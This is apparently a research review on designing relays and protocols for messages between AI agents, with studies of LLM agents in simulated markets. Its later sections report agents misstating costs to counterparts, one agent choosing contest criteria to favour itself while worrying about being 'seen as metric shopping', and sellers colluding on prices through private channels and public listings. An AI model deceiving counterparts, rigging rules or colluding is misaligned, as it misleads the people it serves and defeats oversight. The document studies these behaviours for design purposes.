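In a code learned from reward, the meaning of each message is arbitrary. Condorelli and Furlan had to relabel the messages to compare codes from different runs, because "2" could mean a low need in one run and a high need in another. A supplier's agent may therefore use the same messages with different meanings after it is retrained.

Mismatched codes can be worse than no communication. At a bias of 100, the buyer's agent orders 150 after one message and 650 after the other. If a new supplier's agent swaps the two messages, the buyer's loss rises from 0.0308 to 0.2808, more than three times the loss from ignoring all messages. A builder who replaces one agent should make the other ignore messages until a test with known needs confirms that the two agents share a code.

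One solution is to keep the buyer's agent fixed while the new supplier's agent trains against it. The new agent then faces a single-agent learning problem. Its messages can produce an order of 150 or 650, and it recovers the old code by learning which message produces the order closer to its target. This can work even if the supplier's reward has changed. If the new bias is 200, the buyer's loss is 0.0458 while its agent keeps the old orders, compared with 0.0608 in the equilibrium the two agents would reach if both adjusted.

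Training agents with more partners doesn't automatically produce a code they can use with new ones. *Revisiting Populations in Multiagent Communication* finds that in ordinary population training, receivers adapt to the particular senders they meet, which limits the benefit of having many senders. The paper's alternative is to isolate sender–receiver pairs from one another during part of the learning. Agents trained this way could communicate with agents they had never met, and they tended to develop a shared language. However, these agents had a common goal, and they were tested with new partners, not with an old partner that had been retrained.

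A builder can also anchor the code to labels that already have a meaning, such as the number of servers. Calvano and colleagues simulated some senders that received a small penalty for departing from the natural label, and others that faced some receivers who took every message at face value. In both cases, the senders learned to use the natural labels. If the builder anchors the code in the same way when retraining an agent, the new code is more likely to match the old one.

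## Keeping the relay faithful and the only channel

Even agents that have learned the right code depend on the relay following its announced rule and on having no other way to reach each other. Neither agent can enforce these conditions.

When the supplier wants 250 servers too many, the relay recommends 250 after a low report and 583 after a high one, but it replaces one in ten of the 583 recommendations with 250. If the operator quietly stops making these replacements, this has the same effect as a builder repairing a noisy channel that the agents were trained on. Both sides gain at first (the supplier's loss falls from 0.1250 to 0.1019), so neither has a reason to complain.

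Later, the buyer's agent cuts its order to 83 after a low report, the truth-telling constraint fails, and the two agents drift back to babbling. Yet in each individual month, the relay recommended nothing that the rule forbids.

A second channel does the same damage even if the relay is faithful. Suppose the supplier's agent can write to the buyer's agent directly, and does so whenever it has reported a high need. In about one month in twelve, the buyer's agent learns from this message that a recommendation of 250 is a replacement. It has good reason to believe the message, because a supplier prefers an order of 583 to one of 250 only if its customer's need is above 167. A recommendation of 250 without such a message then always means a low need, so the buyer's agent orders 83 and the supplier's agent starts to exaggerate.

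A builder shouldn't count on a language model acting as the buyer's agent to ignore direct messages from the supplier's agent. In theory it could, and the supplier's agent would then have no reason to send them. But in the tests by Robinson and colleagues, models followed bad advice from an outside adviser even though they could recognize it as bad when asked.

### Ordinary code with a published rule

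The relay's rule fits in a few lines of code that anyone can read, but reading it doesn't prove that the operator's server runs the same code. Checking the server's behavior is hard because the rule allows either recommendation after a high report.

An auditor who sees the reports and recommendations can count the replacements. The chance that an honest relay makes no replacements in 29 high reports is less than 5 percent, so a relay that never makes any would look suspicious after about 35 monthly orders. Telling a 5 percent replacement rate from a 10 percent rate would take about 200 high reports, or 20 years. If the supplier's bias is only 100 servers, the best relay replaces one recommendation in 126, and an auditor would need more than 30 years to notice that the replacements had stopped.

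Counting also fails to detect an operator that makes the right number of replacements but chooses which reports to replace, perhaps to spare a favored customer. It would also fail to detect a fixed cycle, such as replacing every tenth high report. The cycle would do no harm if the supplier's agent were the only one able to predict it, because that agent's report makes no difference in a replacement month and its usual comparison applies in the others. But a buyer's agent that knew the cycle could tell which recommendations of 250 were genuine.

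A better audit fixes the draws in advance:

1. The operator picks a long secret key and publishes a fingerprint of it (a cryptographic hash).
2. The auditor then publishes a random number, so the operator can't have picked the key to get convenient draws.
3. Each month, the relay computes a fingerprint of the key, the auditor's number and the date together. It replaces a high report if the result falls in the lowest tenth of the possible values.
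4. After the orders are final, the operator gives the auditor the key, and the auditor recomputes every draw.

A single wrong recommendation is then enough to prove a breach, provided that the supplier's agent signs its reports and the relay signs its recommendations. But this audit can't detect an operator that secretly tells the buyer what the supplier reported, because the relay's recommendations would all still be correct.

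### A language model told to mediate

A language model could accept reports in ordinary prose, but nobody can verify the rule it follows by reading its prompt, because a model told to make one replacement in ten may make them at a different rate.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to draw random numbers from 15 probability distributions. When each of the 1,000 draws came from a separate request, as it would in a relay, ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. The test can detect deviations too small to matter here, but other experiments found very large ones. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10 answered 7 in 97 percent of 200 calls. If a relay used this model's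 numbers to decide when to replace a high report, it would replace nearly every one if the chosen number was 7 and almost none if it was any other number.

Very low rates, like the one a bias of 100 calls for, may be harder still. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin should land heads 0.5 percent of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent. Special training reduced this to 4.1 percent, still eight times the stated rate. Larger models without the training did no better across the distributions the paper tested. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) also reports that more advanced models don't fix the problem.

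An inexact rate would be tolerable if both agents knew what it was. The table shows the buyer's loss at a bias of 250 once the agents have adjusted to the relay's actual rate.

| High reports replaced | Buyer's loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0833 |
| 1 percent | 0.0704 |
| 3 percent | 0.0655 |
| 10 percent | 0.0625 |
| 20 percent | 0.0641 |
| 68 percent | 0.0767 |
| All | 0.0833 |

But a language model's rate can change with the prompt. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' coin tosses in English and Chinese, and reports that several were nearly even in one language but heavily favored one side in the other. So an auditor who measured the relay's rate on English reports would learn little about its rate on Chinese ones.

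Models can usually identify the right probabilities and fail only when they have to act on them, so the obvious remedy is to let code make the random draw. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models played randomized strategies better once they could run code. But the model must not be able to override the result. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) tested poker-playing agents that restated a decision rule in their own words. The agents misapplied this rule in 13.9 percent of decisions, and in 6.8 percent even when told to apply it mechanically. Nearly all these errors were overly cautious, and a relay with a similar tendency would depart from its rule systematically rather than at random.

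If a relay reads prose, the supplier's agent can also try to argue with it. If a builder needs a model at all, the model should only turn the supplier's text into "low" or "high" and pass that word to code that does the rest.

### A program in attested hardware

Secure hardware can show that the operator is running the published code. The processor signs a fingerprint of the code it has loaded, and either agent's owner can compile the published source and check that the fingerprints match. The owners then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator. The processor also hides the program's memory from the operator, which makes leaks less likely because the operator can't easily read the reports.

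The protection isn't perfect. In 2018, Jo Van Bulck and colleagues demonstrated Foreshadow, an attack that could extract the keys Intel's processors used to sign such statements. Intel patched that flaw, but researchers have since found others.

The operator still decides when the program runs. Suppose the program makes a fresh draw each time, and an operator that sides with the buyer runs it five times on the same high report. The chance of getting 250 every time is one in 100,000, so the buyer's agent would in effect learn the report. Fixing each month's draw in advance prevents this because repeated runs then give the same answer.

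Attestation shows which program is running but not whether its rule is good. If the program is a language model, the hardware can prove which weights and prompt the operator loaded, but that doesn't make the model any better at drawing random numbers.

### How faithfully models pass on messages

A relay that uses a language model to read or write messages also has to convey their content accurately. Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, built a relay called LAAC from three agents running on Claude. One interviewed the sender, the second turned the interview into a structured record, and the third answered the recipient's questions from that record. In a test with five computer science papers and 50 questions, the system answered 82 percent of the answerable questions accurately. When the record didn't contain the answer, the system made one up 31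 percent of the time. In ten runs on the same interview, one limitation the sender mentioned reached the record only seven times. Precise figures could also become phrases such as "high accuracy". Rafi and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and the sample is small.

A larger test had much better results on a simpler task. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote briefs of twelve facts each, such as names, deadlines and port numbers, and passed them along a chain of six model calls. Each call saw only the previous message and had to rewrite the whole brief. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3 percent of the facts survived in every format, and all of them survived when the prompt asked for names and numbers to be kept verbatim. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 61 to 82 percent survived, depending on the format.

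The models didn't correct errors. When Zeng replaced a name with a wrong one halfway through chains of the smaller model, the wrong name was still there at the end in 83 to 100 percent of cases. The briefs were synthetic, and the strong model also graded the results, although exact text matching gave similar results.

Much of the gap between the two studies is probably due to their tasks, since Zeng's models had to restate everything, whereas LAAC had to summarize and answer questions. Zeng suggests the same explanation for an earlier experiment by Ruicheng Ao and colleagues, in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) also finds, for all six models tested, that information gets lost when an agent's short account replaces its experience. An agent that could read the original record while writing its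 note recovered most of the loss. A relay should therefore work from the stored report, not from its own summary of a conversation.

None of these experiments asked a model to withhold or randomize anything. A relay with a perfect score in Zeng's test would be a perfect forwarder, which adds nothing to plain talk between agents with different goals. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports that models can find even complete messages difficult to use, so good copying doesn't guarantee good orders either. Before blaming the relay for a bad order, a builder should give the buyer's agent the correct recommendation directly and see what it does.

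### What agent protocols check

Agents from different companies can already communicate over shared standards. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the best known. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how an agent gets data and uses tools, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) standardizes how agents from different providers work together. An A2A agent publishes a card describing its abilities, and the protocol sets the format of messages and the stages of a task.

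A builder could run a relay as a third A2A agent, but the protocol wouldn't enforce the relay's rule. *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (Sarkar and Sarkar, 2025) discusses "mediators" built on MCP, but these are a software pattern for coordinating components and don't have to satisfy a truth-telling constraint.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, add a verification proxy to A2A. The proxy sits between two agents and compares each message with a schema, a formal list of required fields and rules. For example, an offer must carry the next turn number and can't change the deadline. The proxy returns messages that break a firm rule and flags others that look like mistakes.

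Albayaydh and Zhao measured the proxy's effect in a small experiment, with 30 trials per condition. Pairs of agents running the same Llama model divided two goods that they valued differently. The table shows the joint payoff as a share of the maximum possible.

| | Structured messages, unchecked | Structured messages, checked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard deviation | 0.152 | 0.083 |
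| Llama 4 Scout, average | 0.835 | 0.828 |
| Llama 4 Scout, standard deviation | 0.066 | 0.058 |

The averages barely changed. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasize that the results became less variable with both models, but with so few trials, the change for Llama 4 Scout could easily be chance. They didn't measure the delay that the proxy adds or test pairs of different models. Making the schemas an official A2A extension is still a proposal.

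The proxy checks only the form of a message, so false messages can pass. In a second experiment, the models bid in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, which makes honest bidding the best strategy. The winning bidder valued the item at 90. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 all 30 times, while Llama 3.1 8B's bids ranged from 75 to 100 and were 90 only once. All these bids had a valid form. The inaccurate ones did no harm because the same bidder won anyway, but a schema would also accept a harmful lie. In the server example, a proxy could check that every report is "low" or "high" and every recommendation is 250 or 583, but a relay that had stopped making replacements would still pass every check.

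Structured messages make an exchange easier to audit. *VST* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) gave the messages between financial research agents a fixed structure so that an auditor could replay the exchange step by step. But a program that predicted the agents' later guidance did no better with these messages than with free text containing the same information.

A signature proves who sent a message, which doesn't help if the receiver doesn't trust the sender. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) proposes that messages carry evidence for their claims. A service outside the sending agent's control logs the agent's tool calls. The receiver treats a claim such as "the tests passed" as proven only if a record the agent didn't write supports it. Ghosh tested this on 926 messages, 712 of them false. A receiver using plain A2A accepted all 712, and Ghosh's models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712.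 With the evidence requirement, the receiver accepted ten of the false messages, all based on events that had happened but were out of date. Ghosh designed both the system and the benchmark, and the existing protocols mostly don't attempt this kind of check.

Everyone then has to trust the logging service. The sender also still chooses which records to show, so a supplier's agent could present genuine logs from busy weeks and leave out the quiet ones. For a relay, such records could prove that the supplier reported a high need and that the relay answered 250. They could prove that the need was high only if an independent party had measured it. Without such a measurement, only the incentive created by the relay's rule keeps the report honest.

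### Closing the other routes

A2A helps agents find and contact one another, which a relay's designer has to prevent. The designer can restrict each agent's network access to the relay, but the agents may still be able to pass information through shared files, memory or tools. Researchers have observed agents communicating outside sanctioned channels, so telling them not to isn't enough. If the agents belong to different firms, each firm controls only its own side, and people at the two firms can still phone each other.

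A builder with enough control over both agents to close every side channel may also be able to bind the buyer's order. It could then let the supplier choose any order up to a cap, which gives a loss of 0.0417 instead of the relay's 0.0625. Side channels would do no harm in that case because the buyer's agent couldn't change the order.

### What a relay costs

A relay is a single point of failure. Sarkar and Sarkar raise this concern about MetaGPT, a framework that coordinates its agents centrally. In the server example, a buyer's agent that hears nothing from the relay would order 500, which gives the supplier's agent a reason to make the relay fail. If it could do so at will, it would choose an outage whenever the need was between 125 and 375, which is a quarter of the time.

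The builder can remove this incentive by having the software display 250 whenever the relay doesn't answer. Crashing the relay would then have the same effect as a low report. The buyer's agent couldn't tell an accidental outage from a replacement, so the builder could count outages toward the 10 percent and make fewer deliberate replacements.

The relay also collects private information. One that serves a thousand buyers learns what they all need, and one that asks suppliers about their bias also learns about their margins and idle capacity. Deleting the reports immediately would protect this information but make an audit impossible. Ghosh's log is a compromise that stores a sealed version of the details, which the holder can open selectively. The relay in the server example needs to know only whether the need is above 167, so it shouldn't collect the exact figure.

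The operator's interests may conflict with the rule. A marketplace that earns a commission on every server would like larger orders. If it secretly stops replacing high reports, the average order rises from 500 to 528, and its commission rises too until the buyer's agent notices. A flat fee removes that temptation, but an operator that depends on one large supplier may still favor that supplier. Agents that trust no operator could in principle use cryptography to compute the rule together.

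## Tests in markets of language-model agents

No known experiment has language models communicate through a relay that has to give the sender a reason to be honest. But researchers have started to vary what language-model agents know about each other, mostly in simulated markets, and their results bear on how much a relay should reveal and to whom.

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in three kinds of market. In most runs, copies of one model played every role, and the prompt told each copy to maximize its own gain. The researchers wrote what each agent knew about the others into its prompt, so this information was always true.

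| | Trade | Bargaining | Double auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Two agents swap goods, with up to eight messages | A seller and a buyer haggle over one item, with two, four or six messages | Three buyers and three sellers each submit one price, without talking |
| Little information | Own values only | Own value or cost only | Own value or cost only |
| Coarse information | Also which goods the other agent prefers | Also that some price would benefit both | Also how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost |
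| Full information | Also the other agent's exact values | Also the other agent's exact value or cost | Also everyone's exact values and costs |

### The best offer and the final deal

Suppose agent A has two apples and one pear, and agent B has one apple and two pears. A values each pear at 80 and each apple at 20, and B values them the other way around. If they swap two apples for two pears, each gains 120, and the total of 240 is the most they can achieve. If A gives only one apple for the two pears, both still gain, A by 140 and B by 40, but the total is 180, or 75 percent of the maximum.

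Erdogan and colleagues score both the best offer any agent makes and the outcome the agents reach. If one agent proposes the two-for-two swap but they settle on one apple for two pears, the best offer scores 100 percent and the outcome 75. The 25-point gap means the agents found a good trade but failed to agree on it. If nobody had proposed the better swap, the gap would be zero and the problem would be poor search.

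In one of the study's markets, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents with little information swapped one unit for one, and their total was 50 percent of the maximum. With coarse information, they swapped two for two and reached 100 percent. With full information, agent A gave one unit for two, and the total fell to 75 percent.

The other markets need slightly different scores. In bargaining, every agreement creates the same total gain, so the score measures how evenly the price divides it. If the seller gets a share s, the score is 4s(1 − s), which is 1 for an even split and 0.36 for a 90–10 split. The score is 0 if there is no deal. In the auctions, the "best offer" is the gain if every profitable pair matched by the auction traded.

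### What exact information changed

The table compares outcomes under coarse and full information. It gives only the direction of a change where Erdogan and colleagues describe only the direction.

| Coarse → full information | Trade (share of maximum) | Bargaining (six messages) | Auction (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% → 90.8% | 0.71 → 0.83 | Lower |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% → 79.0% | Higher | Lower |
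| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% → 88.4% | 0.77 → 0.57 | 98.9% → 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% → 85.6% | Higher | 93.6% → 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lower | Higher | 94.6% → 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Lower | 0.71 → 0.17 | 97.4% → 62.1% |

In trade, exact values helped some models find better swaps and led others to push for a larger share. Claude Sonnet 5 made better offers, and both sides gained more. GPT-6 Sol had little room to improve, since it already reached almost 98 percent of the maximum total with coarse information. In markets where B had more room to gain at A's expense, GPT-6 Sol's agents made an average of 0.63 counteroffers per negotiation that raised their own gain and lowered the total. Full information increased this average to 1.50. B's gain rose by 11.1 percent of the maximum total, while A's fell by 22.5 percent. But hard bargaining alone doesn't determine the result, because GPT-6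 Luna also made more of these counteroffers and still achieved a higher total.

In the auctions, the problem was almost entirely the prices that agents bid and asked. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is high enough. For every model, the matched pairs could have achieved more than 99 percent of the maximum gain. But with full information, sellers asked for more above their costs, and buyers bid further below their values for every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was also the only model whose auction results improved.

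One likely reason is that exact values don't determine the price. Suppose an item costs the seller 30 and is worth 80 to the buyer. If both know this, any price from 30 to 80 is an equilibrium as long as both name it. But if the seller asks for 65 and the buyer bids 45, they don't trade, and the auction gives them only one attempt. The study didn't test a relay that recommends a price, but one that recommended 55 to both would solve the problem, because neither could gain by naming a different price alone.

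### When models bargain as theory predicts

In bargaining, full information led some models to agree more often but on much less even terms. Grok 4.7's agents reached a deal in 80 percent of six-message negotiations with coarse information and in all of them with full information, but the deals' average fairness score fell from 0.89 to 0.17. The best offers scored 0.97, so an agent had usually proposed a fair price.

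The order of speaking explains much of this. The last message can only be an acceptance or a rejection, so with an even number of messages, whoever speaks first also makes the last offer. If both agents know the exact gain from a deal, a calculating agent making the last offer can demand nearly all of it, because the other side would get nothing by refusing. GPT-5.1 came close to this in two-message negotiations with full information. Its sellers got 97.3 percent of the gain when they spoke first and 0.4 percent when they spoke second. With coarse information, the figures were 68.8 and 27.4 percent.

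So models that exaggerate by a fixed amount in the cheap-talk benchmark might still calculate carefully when they know what the other side can accept. A designer shouldn't infer from one kind of game that a model never behaves strategically.

GPT-5.1 also became more demanding near the deadline. In six-message negotiations between its own copies, 17 of 30 negotiations with full information reached a final offer, and 13 of those offers demanded more than the agent's previous one. With coarse information, five negotiations reached a final offer, and two of those offers demanded more. The samples are small, and the negotiations that last until the final offer may be the more difficult ones anyway.

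### More goods and more messages

With only two goods, knowing which one the other agent prefers is enough to find the best swap. With ten goods, the agents have to know how much each good is worth to the other side, because exchanging everything that each side has in abundance achieves only 43 to 72 percent of the maximum. Full information improved the best offers of all ten models and the outcomes of nine, while GPT-6 Sol's outcome hardly changed. GPT-5.1 went from 63.8 to 80.4 percent of the maximum. The test used only six basic markets, each in two versions with the names of the goods swapped.

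Longer conversations made up for some of the missing information. When Erdogan and colleagues raised the message limit in two-good trade from two to twelve, GPT-5.1's outcome improved by 30.6 percentage points with little information but by only 2.8 points with full information. Eight of the ten models gained more from the higher limit when they started with little information. The test used only six markets. A higher limit also allows more offers as well as more questions, so part of the gain may come from repeated attempts.

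Longer conversations had a different benefit in bargaining: they weakened the advantage of speaking first. With full information, Claude Opus 5.5's agreements scored an average of 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six. But Grok 4.7's sellers still got 98.7 percent of the gain with six messages when they spoke first.

These results support giving agents time to ask questions when they know little. They don't test the staged protocol from game theory, in which a random draw may end the talk early. The agents talked freely, knew the message limit from the start and could count on using every message, so the results don't show whether the risk of an early end would make a sender more candid.

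### A mediator with and without the facts

Erdogan and colleagues also tested a mediator with four of the models in 30 of the two-good markets. A third copy of the model, instructed to maximize the total gain, proposed a trade, and the two agents privately accepted or rejected it. When the mediator knew the exact values, the outcomes were close to the maximum. When it had little or coarse information, the agents did better by talking directly, because they could learn from each other's replies while the mediator had to propose a trade using only what it already knew.

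When agents talked directly in the same markets, all four models did better with coarse information than with full information. Exact values were therefore most useful to the mediator, which had no stake in how the agents divided the gain. This supports the basic idea of a relay, although the mediator also differed from the negotiating agents in its prompt, objective and way of communicating.

The researchers didn't test whether the agents would tell such a mediator the truth. They supplied the values themselves, so the agents had no chance to lie. In the example with apples and pears, suppose A claims that an apple is worth 60 to it and a pear only 40. The two-for-two swap then looks like a loss for A, so the mediator can't propose it. The best trade that seems to benefit both is one apple for two pears. A actually gains 140 from this trade, compared with 120 if it is honest, but the total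 gain for both agents falls from 240 to 180. If B tells the matching lie, the mediator proposes swapping A's only pear for B's only apple, which both reject.

A mediator that only maximizes the reported total thus violates the truth-telling constraint. Near-perfect results with true values don't show how it would perform with reported ones.

Models sometimes misstate their values when they talk directly. In one bargaining session, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. In its private reasoning, the buyer then estimated the seller's cost at somewhat above 25. The buyer eventually offered 26, just under its own value of 26.6, and the seller refused, giving up a profit of 3.6. Erdogan and colleagues caution that this single conversation doesn't prove that the seller intended to deceive or that the false claim changed the buyer's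 behavior.

The agent receiving a message can also make mistakes. In 13 of 180 negotiations with little or coarse information, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have lost it money, and the software blocked the deal. In 11 of those 13 cases, the model had concluded in its written reasoning that it should reject the offer. A model that acts against its own conclusion might also ignore a relay's recommendation when following it would be better.

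### Why coarse information isn't added noise

Less precise information often led to better outcomes in the auctions, but that information contained no randomness. Every agent received the same kind of fact each time and could rely on it completely, so these results don't support using an unreliable channel.

It also differs from the coarse messages in the server example, which the receiver believes only because the sender has no reason to send a different message. The researchers vouched for the information. In bargaining, for example, they wrote in the prompt that a verifier had confirmed that a profitable price existed. The same claim from a seller would have been less convincing. A builder could copy this arrangement with a program that compares both sides' price limits and reveals only whether a deal is possible, but the program would need some way to get the true limits.

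The harm also has a different cause. In the server example, only the buyer's agent places an order, and it loses nothing if it knows the need. In these markets, exact information can hurt both agents because each can use what it learns to demand more from the other. Adding noise to a supplier's report wouldn't address that problem.

Even whether full information helps or hurts depends on which models are playing. In auctions between different models, all six pairings that Erdogan and colleagues tried did worse with full information, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. Three of those pairings included Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had done better with full information against copies of itself. In trade, full information raised the gains of Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 by 10.8 to 23.8 points when they played each other. Builders therefore need to test the specific combination of models they plan to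 use.

The study ran the models at low reasoning effort, and the exact percentages could change at a different setting. They could also change if the models played the same markets again. The margins of error reflect differences between markets, but not this variation.

### Mediators that act for the agents

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a mediator that acts for the agents that delegate to it, like the one in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It passes on no information, and in *CoopEval* the agents all know its rule in advance.

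In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A relay that recommends cooperation can't help, because each agent gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does. A mediator can instead announce that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent has delegated, delegating brings 2 and acting alone brings at most 1. If the other hasn't, delegating brings at least as much as acting alone.

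Tewolde and colleagues compared this with other arrangements in four such games, using six models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows a simulation of what happens as users switch to the models that earn the most.

| | Average over all pairings | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
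| No special arrangement | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their own history visible | 0.32 | Not tested |
| The same, plus the history of their past partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract with payments between agents | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Each model proposed a rule for the mediator, all of them voted, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. Weaker models often failed to delegate when delegating would have benefited them. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still randomized to stay unpredictable, and its average score with a mediator was only 0.24. Tewolde and colleagues also let the models state probabilities and used ordinary code to make the random draws, which avoids models' difficulty with randomizing.

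For the server example, the closest equivalent is a binding rule such as capped discretion. *CoopEval* provides some evidence that capable models would voluntarily accept such a rule when it benefits them. But no agent in these games had private facts to report, so the games did not test honesty.

### Observations from larger groups

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bargained over real goods for the company's employees and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 agents took part, and in two of the four runs each participant had an even chance of being represented by a smaller model. People with the stronger model got better outcomes. The experiment didn't compare message formats, but a relay that accepts only "low" or "high" would leave less room for differences in persuasive skill than free conversation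 does.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that bear more directly on messages. In one, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any of them might lie. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. A simple program in the same experiment ignored the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it. A builder with several senders could run that check in code instead of relying on the model to notice lies.

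Agents can fail to share information even when their goals match. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among individual agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A relay that hides information would make the problem worse. The obvious remedy is for every agent to send all its facts to one decision-maker before discussion starts.

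Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. This tendency could spoil the jointly controlled lottery in a staged dialogue. If both agents are copies of a model that always picks 7, the remainder is always 5 and the talk always stops. Ordinary code, rather than the agents, should therefore pick the numbers.

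Another experiment shows a risk of letting an agent with a stake in the outcome write the rule. Three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, and they kept undoing one another's work. Some Mythos 5 agents ended the conflict by proposing a performance contest. One of them chose criteria that looked neutral but were likely to favor its own language, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping."

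*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes real incidents in which agents opened the kind of side channels a relay's designer has to close. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the sellers still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Closing every message channel isn't enough if agents can communicate through the prices and orders the market has to show them.
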